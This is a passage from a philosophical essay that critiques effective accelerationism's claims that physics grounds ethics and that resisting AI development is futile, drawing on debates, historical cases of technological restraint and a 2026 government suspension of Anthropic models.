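Some readers who commented on the *Notes* raised Huxley's objection independently. One imagined a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines, telling her family it is the will of the universe that the disease consume her so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can return to the soil. Another pointed out that evolution favours the viruses that spread best, so by the same logic we should presumably give up vaccines and design the most contagious virus we can. This reader added that we should also demolish tall buildings, because gravity pulls things down.

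To satisfy Hume, the founders would need the premise that people should promote whatever the universe favours. These examples work against that premise, which nobody believes. They are less effective against the founders' intended view, since a dead patient captures no free energy and a plague would set civilisation back. But anyone who makes that defence is favouring civilisation over the virus when both are natural tendencies, and needs a reason for the choice other than that nature produced civilisation.

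One supporter saw this and gave the most straightforward reply that anybody has made. The idea, he wrote, isn't to let things happen because the universe wills them. It is to recognise that life is "the thing worth expanding". Viruses that wipe people out are bad because humans have the best chance of taking life to other planets. His argument has an openly moral premise:

1. Life is good, and more of it is better.
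2. Technology gives life its best chance to spread.
3. So people should develop technology.

Hume's objection doesn't apply to this argument, and neither does Moore's, since the supporter doesn't define "good". It is also no longer an argument from physics. If thermodynamics turned out to hinder life, premise 1 would be just as plausible, and perhaps more urgent.

The supporter still has to defend premise 1 on its own merits, and its details make that hard. He defined life as whatever captures free energy to preserve its own state of matter. Bacteria fit that definition, and those on Earth contain far more carbon than all the animals. If he doesn't want a planet covered in bacteria, he needs to explain why some kinds of life are worth more than others. He was also unsure whether artificial intelligence would qualify, because it might lack any deep-seated drive to replicate. Nor does the premise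 imply that we should build AI quickly, so two people who both want life to spread can disagree completely about the pace. When his opponent argued that even a thousand years of careful discussion would be a smaller loss than a small chance of turning the whole universe into the wrong thing, the supporter called the point fair and replied only that some other disaster might wipe us out in the meantime.

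### Can "ought" mean "probable"?

Verdon wants more than a moral premise that people are free to reject, and he has given a personal reason for looking to physics. On a 2023 Twitter Spaces call, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that mathematicians and physicists can reason themselves into nihilism when they learn that the universe may end in heat death and conclude that there is no point. He said that understanding the forces that produced life and intelligence pulled him out of it. His story is sympathetic, but the nihilistic conclusion already crosses Hume's gap between facts and values, because it doesn't follow from the stars burning out that nothing matters. Verdon accepted that kind of inference and looked for a more hopeful fact to base it on.

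He has also answered Hume directly, in a Twitter thread that mocks "doomers" for saying that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". He wrote that you literally can, because non-equilibrium thermodynamics lets you work out what ought to be, which he equates with "what is probable", from the free energy a system dissipates over time.

If "ought" meant "is probable", nobody could say that something bad was likely to happen, but Verdon often does. He described to Hsu a future in which a world government controls the only powerful AI and uses it to manufacture the public's consent, and said he would rather die than let it happen. Presumably he would still oppose that future if the odds of it rose to 90 per cent.

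He knows this. The next part of the thread admits that he is "purposefully misconstruing the two definitions", and then makes a more serious argument that the two will converge:

1. People judge what ought to be by the values of their culture.
2. Cultures compete, and the value systems that survive are the ones that make their adherents grow.
3. Growth of this kind is a product of the thermodynamic process that also produced genetic evolution.
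4. So, over time, what people think ought to be will come to match what is thermodynamically probable.

Premise 1 is partly true, and premise 2 has some merit. If two cultures start at equal size and one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 1 per cent, after 300 years the first will be about 19 times as large and make up 95 per cent of the total. But values can also spread by conversion, without contributing to the growth of the people who hold them. Christian monks have been celibate for some 1,700 years and have kept up their numbers by recruiting. Premise 3 depends on the physics that Verdon has not yet supplied.

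The main problem is the conclusion, which is only a prediction about what people will believe. The calculation about the two cultures gives the same result whether the faster-growing one is kind or keeps slaves. If survival made values right, human sacrifice would have been right in the Aztec capital until 1521, when Spanish soldiers and smallpox ended it. Most people would rather say that it was always wrong and that the conquest was wrong too. Anyone who agrees is judging cultures by a standard other than success, and the thread's argument doesn't allow for one.

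### Is pleasure only a gauge?

In 2026 Verdon gave a different reply, this time attacking the view that happiness matters. He argues that people who hold this view mistake a measuring instrument for the thing it measures. He describes pleasure and pain as each a "gradient of your estimator of persistence", meaning that they tell an organism whether its chances of survival are rising or falling. On his account, pain warns that you may be about to die, and a break-up hurts because it lowers your chance of passing on your genes. Since these signals are unreliable, he thinks it would be better to pursue persistence itself and to track it by the capture of free energy, which physicists can measure. He told Hsu that suffering, from the standpoint of physics, is "not even an objective thing".

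The biology is reasonable, since pain does warn us of damage and we surely feel it because of natural selection. Verdon's worry about slot machines is also fair, because a life of only artificial pleasure would be missing something. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued this in 1974 with an imaginary machine that could give people any experience they liked. But he thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not because they want to survive longer.

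If pain mattered only as a sign of danger, it wouldn't matter when there was no danger, or when it made no difference to the danger. Suppose two patients have the same operation with the same chance of survival, but only one is under anaesthetic. Everybody would rather be that patient. An elderly widower's grief may have no bearing on his chance of having children, but his family would still want to comfort him. In the opposite case, a patient lives fifty extra years but is permanently unconscious, and few people think those years would do the patient much good.

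The argument also undermines more than Verdon intends. He discounts pleasure because selection gave it to us for the sake of something else, but selection also gave us the wish to persist. In the same interview, he says that evolution selects for the desire to pass on one's genes, and he calls this desire a "bias" that our ancestors needed in order to have descendants. He then asks people to step outside the game and take an impartial view of every tribe and subculture competing to survive. Someone who really did this, and dropped every preference that evolution had installed, would have no reason to want civilisation to last either. Physics can be used to predict how long a system will hold together, but not to show that lasting longer is better.

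Verdon could say that persistence isn't a preference, because every system maximises it regardless of preference. But then there is little need for a movement to promote it. Or he could say that a value can be sound even though evolution produced it, as most people think about their love for their children. That is a good answer, but someone who thinks that suffering is bad can give the same one.

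A quantity isn't valuable just because physicists can measure it objectively. They can measure a civilisation's mass, for example, but that doesn't make mass valuable. Verdon compares critics who find e/acc insufficiently human-centred to people who shouted at Galileo for denying that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. But Galileo's claim was about where the planets are, not about what is valuable. The closest parallel in ethics is probably the argument that a being's pain counts whether or not the being is human. Verdon treats that argument as a joke, citing effective altruists' "strange obsession" with shrimp farms as an example of how concern for pleasure and pain goes wrong.

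He doesn't stick to the theory when he discusses particular cases. He says people who settle on Mars could adapt by having millions of children, of whom a select few survive while the rest "suffer and die", or by engineering the genes in advance. He recommends engineering, and gives the suffering as a reason. He would also rather die than live under a totalitarian AI, which shows that he values things other than persistence. These are good instincts, and his moral theory would be better if it accounted for them.

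### Growth as a means

In early 2024, Connor Leahy tried to pin down Verdon's final goal in a debate on the podcast MLStreetTalk. They discussed whether to optimise for growth or for value, and the distinction between "is" and "ought". Leahy pressed Verdon to name what he wanted maximised, then asked what would follow from having a great deal of it. When Verdon said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, not entropy, Leahy asked whether its supporters should therefore want to collapse the false vacuum. In some theories of physics, empty space isn't in its lowest possible energy state. If any part of it dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, releasing a colossal amount of energy and destroying everything it reached.

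Some listeners thought this was an unfair trick, because people who say they value something normally mean within reason. Others replied that Verdon claims to get his values from an equation, and that the exponential in Crooks's theorem contains no such limit. The better defence is that free energy has to be usable, and nobody could use the energy of an explosion that had just destroyed them. That defence is correct, but accepting it means accepting most of Leahy's point, since energy then matters because somebody can use it, and what they use it for matters too.

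During the debate, Verdon granted that free energy and growth are not the only things he values for their own sake. If he went further and treated growth purely as a means, he would have a good argument. More energy and better technology usually help people get more of whatever they want, from medicine to telescopes, so people with very different values all have a reason to favour growth. This argument doesn't commit the fallacy, because the "ought" comes from what people want. Andreessen and the other investors hold roughly this view too.

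But the value of a means depends on its results, which people have to check case by case. A new power station is worth building if it does more good than harm. More energy greatly improves health and lengthens life for people who have very little, but does much less for people who already use a lot. If a particular technology might kill its users, the general usefulness of growth doesn't settle whether to build it this year or in ten years, after more testing. An accelerationist who defends growth as a means has the same aims as many of his opponents and disagrees with them about the risks. Verdon hasn't kept to this position, and in 2026 he was again calling a civilisation's total intelligence "the ultimate good".

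### Do cleverer minds want better things?

The remaining reply is about minds rather than physics. Some accelerationists deny the "orthogonality thesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The standard example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. They deny the thesis because, if it is true, filling the universe with intelligence might produce nothing worth having, and Verdon's ultimate good needs at least a qualification.

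Nick Land argued on his blog in the 2010s against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Whatever an intelligent agent wants, it will do better if it becomes more intelligent and gains more resources. Believers in orthogonality accept this, but treat these aims only as means to other ends. Land thought they were the real ends, because they are the only goals that advanced minds are sure to share. He concluded that intelligence has a purpose of its own, which is more intelligence.

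An accelerationist writer known as lumpenspace, who credits Land with ridding him of the orthogonality thesis, has developed the idea. He doesn't consider himself part of Verdon's team and says he cares little for thermodynamics. In 2026 he defended his view against the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The cleverer a creature is, the more complex its goals are, and the more able it is to examine and change them.
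2. An agent that wants intelligence will out-compete one that wants anything else.
3. So the minds that come to dominate the future won't have dull goals such as making paperclips.
4. So the future will contain far more value than the present does.

For step 1, he lists a thermostat, an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person, and says that none of them combines "godlike means" with "insect-like ends". He wouldn't expect John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the twentieth century, to devote himself to becoming the world's best sudoku player. Shapira replied with the example of Jiro Ono, a Tokyo chef of obvious ability who has spent his life trying to make perfect sushi. A more important objection is that every animal on the list came out of the same evolutionary process, and people might build an AI quite differently. Boredom is part of how human minds work, but Shapira asked where it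 would come from in a program that nobody had designed to get bored.

Lumpenspace expects a reflective machine to notice that its goal is an accident of training and to move on to something better. But it might notice and not care, just as plenty of people know that evolution gave them their affections just as accidentally and still keep them. The objection to Verdon's attack on pleasure applies here too, because learning where a value came from isn't enough to make anyone give it up.

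The second step is the strongest. After Shapira got lumpenspace to agree that a machine could have a dull goal, lumpenspace's claim became that such a machine would lose to rivals that wanted intelligence for its own sake. That may be right while the competition lasts. But an agent that only wants copies of itself also has good reason to become clever. It could put its intelligence into research and defence, as Shapira described, and fill the territory behind its borders with stupid copies. Once it had beaten its rivals, nobody would be left to punish it. Lumpenspace has argued elsewhere that no winner escapes competition for long. The British Empire dominated much of the world, then stagnated and broke up, and its parts kept competing. But empires have to hand power to new people with their own ideas, while software might copy its goals exactly for as long as it had hardware.

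On this step the two sides are also partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, that a paperclip-making superintelligence is possible, from a strong form, that building one needn't be any harder, or produce a less stable mind, than the goal itself requires. Both forms concern what a competent engineer could build. Lumpenspace accepts the weak form and mostly argues about which minds would emerge from competition. Many defenders of orthogonality agree that competition would favour some goals over others.

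Even if lumpenspace is right about all this, step 4 doesn't follow. Shapira asked him whether greater intelligence leads to morality. He first said no, and added that he knew only that the new goals wouldn't be boring. A few minutes later he said that morality and intelligence go together. He also accepts that a superintelligence's world might look horrible to us, and compares us to an australopithecine, an early relative of modern humans, seeing a modern city. He is glad that those creatures had no chance to align us with their values.

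This shows that our horror wouldn't prove the future bad, but not that the future would be good. Whoever wins will be glad that nobody stopped them, even if they are a race of contented paperclip-makers. Shapira tried to find a limit by guessing that at least a fifth of all the humans who ever lived would, on hearing a full description of modern life, think we were doing fairly well on the whole. Nobody can run that survey, but passing it would at least require some continuity between their values and ours. Lumpenspace promises a kind of value we can't understand, and it's hard to see what evidence anyone could have for that.

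The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed a middle position, which she calls obliqueness, that greater intelligence affects an agent's values but doesn't determine them. If that is correct, an AI that becomes more intelligent might drift away from the goals its makers gave it and still not adopt goals they would call good.

### What a moral naturalist would have to show

Goodness could still be a natural property, as many philosophers believe. They reply to Moore that a question can be open even when the answer is yes. Before modern chemistry, someone who knew what "water" meant could still have wondered whether water was H₂O. Goodness could likewise be the capture of free energy even though people can sensibly doubt it, so critics who quote Moore as if he had settled the matter are overconfident.

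Chemists accepted that water was H₂O because it explained a great deal about how water behaves. Verdon's claim that goodness is energy capture would have to do the same for morality, and explain why cruelty is bad and why people ought to keep their promises. Applied to slavery, it implies that a slave plantation was wrong only because it captured too little energy, and that a more productive plantation would have been less wrong. This gets the case backwards, and the theory would need very impressive successes elsewhere to make up for it. Verdon told Hsu that he is working on papers with people from Karl Friston's lab. Those might define persistence more exactly, but a better definition won't show that persistence is the same thing as goodness.

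Other kinds of naturalism look more promising and less like e/acc. The American philosopher Richard Boyd suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. Energy would matter a great deal on this view, because the whole cluster depends on it. Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), argued that we judge a living thing by what its own kind needs in order to flourish, so that an oak needs deep roots and a wolf needs to hunt with its pack. Verdon wants a morality that applies to any "lifelike" matter, whatever it is made of, but lifelike matter in general doesn't have a way of life, so Foot's method would be of very little use to him.

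An accelerationist could adopt Boyd's view and keep most of the programme, including the enthusiasm for cheap energy and the dislike of concentrated power. They would have to drop the claim that physics settles the moral question, and argue about what each technology does for the people who live with it. Some of Verdon's supporters use neither this reply nor any of the others. When accused of the naturalistic fallacy, they answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That is a prediction about what will happen, and a person could believe it and still think the outcome would be terrible.

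## Is it futile to resist a technology?

Verdon and other accelerationists argued on Twitter Spaces that fighting the universe is pointless. A critic who heard them found this strange coming from people who pride themselves on boldness, because it amounts to advice to give in.

Accelerationists run together four claims when they give this advice:

- Progress is a law of nature, so nobody can stop it.
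- People can slow down if they like, but they will lose to those who don't. Verdon's slogan for this is "accelerate or die".
- Slowing AI everywhere would take a world government that policed every computer.
- Inventions arrive once the earlier inventions they depend on exist, whatever anybody chooses.

Accelerationists fear a world government because they think it could stop progress. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that progress is a law of nature, since even a world government couldn't stop a law of nature.

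### Why argue for the inevitable?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the fullest recent statement of the claim that inventions are inevitable. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all jobs, and their argument doesn't use Verdon's thermodynamics. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". But an outcome can be certain without being good, and it would be odd to campaign for something that is certain to happen anyway.

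Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that Marx and Calvin both acted as if the future were open. Marx thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start one, and Calvin thought God had already chosen the saved but still preached to convert people.

If technological progress is inevitable, accelerationists seem to have no reason to work for it. This resembles the ancient "idle argument", which says that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you needn't call a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you might be fated to recover by calling one. An accelerationist could likewise say that progress is certain because accelerationists will work for it. But then the outcome depends on what people do, including those who want to slow AI. Barnett and colleagues can't give this reply anyway, since they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless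 of what choices we make now". On their view, recruits can change only when the technologies arrive, and people who want AI to come later can also try to influence the timing.

Verdon has the same difficulty. He told Hsu that people don't have the power to stop progress, and later that the world is "way more steerable than you think". He said he had set out to steer American policy and the direction of technology, and that things would have gone badly if nobody had. He also believes in hyperstition, the idea that a belief can help make itself true, and warns that people who dwell on an AI catastrophe are making one more likely. These claims are compatible if people can steer progress but not stop it. That view is sensible, but it implies that his opponents can steer progress too.

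Even when a technology is certain to arrive, its timing and safeguards may still be undecided. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread Kulveit started about the Mechanize essay, a commenter pointed out that a driver can stop a car going at 60 miles an hour with the brakes or with a wall. In the same thread, Barnett said he wants to speed AI up because faster progress would bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. He didn't appeal to inevitability, and his reason would be just as good if AI were easy to stop.

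### A law or a trend

Verdon calls progress "a fundamental law of nature" and ties it to the second law of thermodynamics. Physics doesn't support this, because thermodynamics doesn't determine how fast anything happens. The historical evidence for a trend is better. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own course whatever people choose. In a 2025 podcast interview with Wiblin, he noted that the most energy any civilisation can handle, the height of buildings and the speed of transport have risen over the long run. Archaeologists also generally find simpler societies the deeper they dig.

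Dafoe thinks scholars have been too quick to dismiss patterns like these. From about the 1980s, many historians of technology studied how particular inventions came about, and found people with competing ideas making decisions but no sign of a larger force. He compares them to scientists who study how wind and stones make ripples and who laugh at a colleague for claiming that the Moon moves the sea. The colleague is right about the tides, though he can't explain how the Moon causes them. Dafoe thinks a scholar's conclusions depend partly on the scale at which he looks.

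A trend that holds over thousands of years still allows very different outcomes in any one decade, or even any one millennium. Drago points to the geared device that Greeks built in the second century BC to track the heavens, after which nobody made anything so complex until the fourteenth century AD. Verdon admits that progress has "fluctuations", but this one lasted about 1,500 years, far longer than most people who want to slow AI have in mind.

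### What happens to those who slow down?

Hsu put the case for "accelerate or die" to Verdon as a thought experiment. If one region of the world slowed AI down and the other didn't restrain it, the second would dominate and the first would become irrelevant. Verdon agreed, and he applies the idea to individuals too. He says accelerationists have a literal evolutionary advantage, and that their genes and ideas are more likely to be passed on than those of a pessimist in a bunker.

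The claim about genes is probably false. Hsu joked that people who dislike progress can always join the Amish, who restrict their use of modern technology. The Amish are doing very well by Verdon's own test. Their population in North America grew from about 6,000 in 1900 to around 400,000 now, while South Korea, one of the most technologically advanced countries, has far too few births to replace its population.

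But they can live as they do because a modern state protects them, and the claim is much stronger when applied to competition between states. Dafoe makes the best case for it. An opponent of determinism once wrote that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe answers that military and economic competition "forces us through". If one group adopts a useful technology, its rivals must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology faster when competition between them is stronger, because their leaders fear attack or coercion.

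Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gun-making under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Dafoe exaggerates when he says that the Japanese forgot the technology, since many villages and lords kept old matchlocks, but they certainly stopped keeping up with advances in it. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demanded trade. Within fifteen years the shogunate had collapsed, and Japan began learning all it could from the West.

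Japan's case supports Dafoe but not the slogan "accelerate or die", because Japan survived more than two centuries of staying behind and then caught up in a few decades. Wiblin suggested that the sea had protected it, and that a country on the plains of Asia would have had much less time. So the pressure to keep up varies with a country's neighbours and geography. It also varies over time, and Dafoe thinks military competition has weakened a good deal in the modern era.

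Competition can also be a reason for rivals to agree. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to build a powerful AI system. Each values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if anybody builds. If both build and nothing goes wrong, each has an even chance of winning. The expected results for one company are:

| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
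| --- | --- | --- |
| **It builds** | −55 | −10 |
| **It waits** | −100 | 0 |

If the rival builds, the company should build too, because waiting doesn't protect it from the catastrophe. "Accelerate or die" is right about that case. But if the rival waits, the company does best by waiting, so both would be content to wait if each could trust the other to. If the risk is only 5 per cent, building while the rival waits is worth 45, so each company would break any agreement that nobody enforced. In this example, building becomes the better choice against a waiting rival once the risk falls below about 9 per cent. How hard it is to slow down therefore depends partly on how dangerous the companies think AI is, and people can change their minds about that.

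Grace (2022) also argues, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that a machine that would probably destroy its makers is as useless to them as one nobody wants, so they have no underlying economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because they don't believe the warnings. Accelerationists mostly don't believe the warnings, so they see only the benefits a country would give up by not building it.

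### Do inventions arrive on schedule?

Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover technologies rather than design them. Their best evidence is how often several people invent the same thing at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. British and German engineers each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

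These cases show convincingly that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Bell, we would still have telephones. But the cases provide little evidence about the effect of a rule that applies to everyone. Bell and Gray lived under the same patent law and hoped to sell to the same customers, and the British and German engineers both worked in countries that were preparing for war. If a society changes what it pays for or permits, it changes the conditions for all its inventors at once.

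The evidence is also biased, because inventions that nobody made when they could have are much harder to notice than simultaneous inventions. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed what the mould did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, a simple device that let one person weave much faster.

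Barnett and colleagues also say that isolated civilisations converged on the same technologies, including the wheel. Drago replies that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago rejects this because they could have used wheelbarrows, and because the Incas loaded goods onto llamas' backs but never harnessed them to carts. He may overestimate how useful a cart would be on a mountain path. Either way, isolated civilisations tended to converge, but with large exceptions.

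He also complains that the Mechanize argument can't be tested, because its defenders can say that an abandoned technology never offered a decisive advantage and that one adopted late still arrived in the end. This is only partly fair, since Barnett and colleagues make a fairly definite prediction that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. They deny only that people can give up such a technology entirely, and they accept that people may be able to delay or regulate it, which is all that most of their critics need.

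### Restraints that held and restraints that failed

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations passed a non-binding declaration against it. Scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, so the obstacle is no longer purely technical, but nobody has credibly shown a cloned child. Barnett and colleagues accept that this appears to be a real counterexample, but reply that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to bring much competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. This is a good reply, because AI brings benefits quickly, and cloning shows only that people can leave a feasible technology alone when its benefits come slowly.

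Restraint on editing human embryos has been less complete. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a year later a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Most scientists condemned him and the practice did not spread, but by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to pursue it.

The Asilomar rules of 1975 delayed genetic engineering and made it safer without stopping it. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which required the strictest containment for the riskiest experiments and still forbade some. The American government issued guidelines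 in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later as the fears faded. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. However, the field was small and most of its researchers depended on public grants, while AI companies have far more money at stake.

Supersonic airliners are limited evidence that resistance to a technology can work. The US Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor. The ban had lasted for half a century when Donald Trump ordered an end to it in 2025. But Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, so airlines might have given up on it anyway.

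The history of biological weapons offers some support to both sides. Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and an international ban took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Anthrax that leaked from one of its plants in 1979 killed at least 66 people. Verdon told Hsu that if America and China agreed to pause AI, both would continue in secret because there was "too much upside", and the Soviet programme is the best precedent for his prediction. But this history doesn't support "accelerate or die" well, because the United States gave up biological weapons and didn't lose the Cold War, although it still had nuclear weapons.

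Nuclear power is the hardest case for the accelerationist claim that resistance is futile, because accelerationists themselves complain that it was blocked. In his manifesto, Andreessen blames excessive caution and calls this perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. If he is right, opponents can hold back a technology for fifty years. American utilities ordered no new reactors between 1978 and the late 2000s and cancelled more than a hundred that they had ordered earlier. Germany closed its last three in 2023. France, with the same science, gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Rising costs and slower growth in demand also contributed to the American decline, so regulation and protest were not the only causes. But if the universe favours capturing free energy, as accelerationists argue, it is hard to think of a technology that should have spread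 more readily.

Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas did the same job. They say the proper test is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. But the history of nuclear weapons only partly supports their argument. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments considered or began, and finds that most of them ended without a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while rich countries such as Germany and Japan have none. Many of the countries that abstained had American protection, which is a kind of substitute. Nuclear weapons also still exist, so Barnett and colleagues are right that humanity as a whole didn't give them up.

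Accelerationists can also point to clear failures of restraint. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers and still couldn't hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition, and the software spread over the internet anyway. In all three cases, governments were trying to contain something that was mostly information, and a single copy was enough to defeat them.

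Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint. Some are doubtful. For example, he says that American buyers switched from electric cars to petrol ones partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. He is probably right, however, that people underestimate how common restraint is, because successfully banned technologies are little known. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and made no money along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public was hostile. Writing in 2022, he thought that AI mostly lacked these features. The public has become much more hostile since then, but the commercial incentive to develop AI has grown even more.

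### Would control need a world government?

Hsu argued that if every country but Singapore agreed to limit AI, Singapore would keep building and win. Hsu concluded that control requires a world government, and that whoever runs it will rule everybody else. Verdon added that this government would have to control "every ounce of compute" and everyone trying to build a computer in a basement, and ban whole branches of knowledge. Hsu compared this to the novel *Dune*, in which building a thinking machine carries the death penalty.

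Singapore couldn't train a leading AI model alone. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest details. A handful of governments could therefore limit the supply of chips without searching private property. Countries also limit nuclear weapons without a world government, through a treaty and an inspectorate, though that system is imperfect. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

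Grace thinks people who call coordination impossible have imagined only its most extreme form. Researchers can agree on when to stop, funders can move their money, and public disapproval can affect thousands of decisions about jobs and laws. She also says people tend to treat any pressure to develop a technology as infinitely strong, and so dismiss any delay that can't last forever. Measures like hers would probably slow AI only a little if the leading companies were determined to continue.

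The United States has tested the more forceful approach since October 2022, when it barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The export controls are meant to keep America ahead, not to slow AI in general, but they show how much pressure governments can apply through hardware. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek nonetheless released a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. The controls made Chinese progress harder but did not prevent it. Washington has also been inconsistent. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, complaining in June 2026 that the same administration wanted to export advanced chips to China and keep American AI models from the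 British.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Ball was reacting to the most direct evidence so far about whether a government can hold back AI. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had given a small group of users access to Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. It had then released Fable to the general public, with the same underlying abilities but stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order on 12 June that required it to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in America. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers that night because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

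Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company thought the weakness was minor, and said that rival models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. It said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new releases. But it said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

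Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested that the White House might finally have imposed the pause safety experts had long asked for. But on 26 June the government allowed about a hundred American organisations to use Mythos again, as Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported. On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that this put the leading AI companies roughly back where they had been, except that Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for judging such weaknesses.

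A letter from one government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, so the claim that control requires a world government is wrong, at least for a model that one company runs on its own computers. The letter couldn't have recalled a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, people had already downloaded. It also didn't stop anyone from training new models, and Anthropic's competitors carried on as usual. The episode shows that a state can block access to AI, but it is much less certain that one could hold back the research for years.

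The administration acted because it feared that hostile foreigners would use the models. Verdon and Dafoe mostly discuss how competition between countries pushes them to adopt a technology, but here it led a government to hold one back. This can happen when a government thinks that a new technology will help its enemies more than itself. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, thought that the administration had miscalculated, and told his followers that the order would drive Chinese-born researchers back to China.

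Verdon told Hsu that Anthropic had "kind of" done this to itself by concentrating on cybersecurity, and that the company's loss of control over its own model showed the danger of centralising AI. If OpenAI and xAI had also had models as strong as Mythos, he said, "we wouldn't be having this conversation". He is probably right that restraint gets harder as more companies reach the frontier. But this means that whether resistance is futile depends partly on policy. A movement that works to spread AI power as widely as possible is helping to make AI impossible to restrain, so it can't present that outcome as inevitable.

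### How long could a restraint last?

Of the four claims, the one about competition withstands the objections best, in the form Dafoe gives it. A technology that brings large and quick advantages will probably spread eventually, and a country that refuses it alone will face growing pressure to adopt it. AI fits that description better than cloning or supersonic flight does. A sceptic in the LessWrong thread argued that humanity might learn to act together over a century or more, but that AI is a problem for the next few decades. Anyone who hopes to prevent advanced AI permanently needs to answer that argument.

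Most proposals to slow AI are more modest, and how feasible they are to enforce depends greatly on the length of the delay. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three each year. If that continued, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and two in ten. Governments could enforce a limit for the first few years by monitoring chip factories and large data centres. After ten years they would have to look for pairs of chips in private homes, and Verdon's description of what control requires would be close to the truth. A limit would delay these dates by restraining the laboratories that develop the better methods, but it is unlikely to postpone them forever.

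Dafoe is doubtful about a subtler kind of steering, in which people change the order of inventions without changing the overall pace. His example is the seatbelt, which engineers could have had ready before the first cars. To change the order on purpose, someone has to find two workable paths that nobody is already following and predict which will turn out better. Knowledge of such paths is scarce because businesses pay well for it, and knowledge of which path is better is scarcer. He still thinks the idea is important, since the whole field of AI safety is an attempt at this kind of steering.

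## Would open competition keep AI safe?

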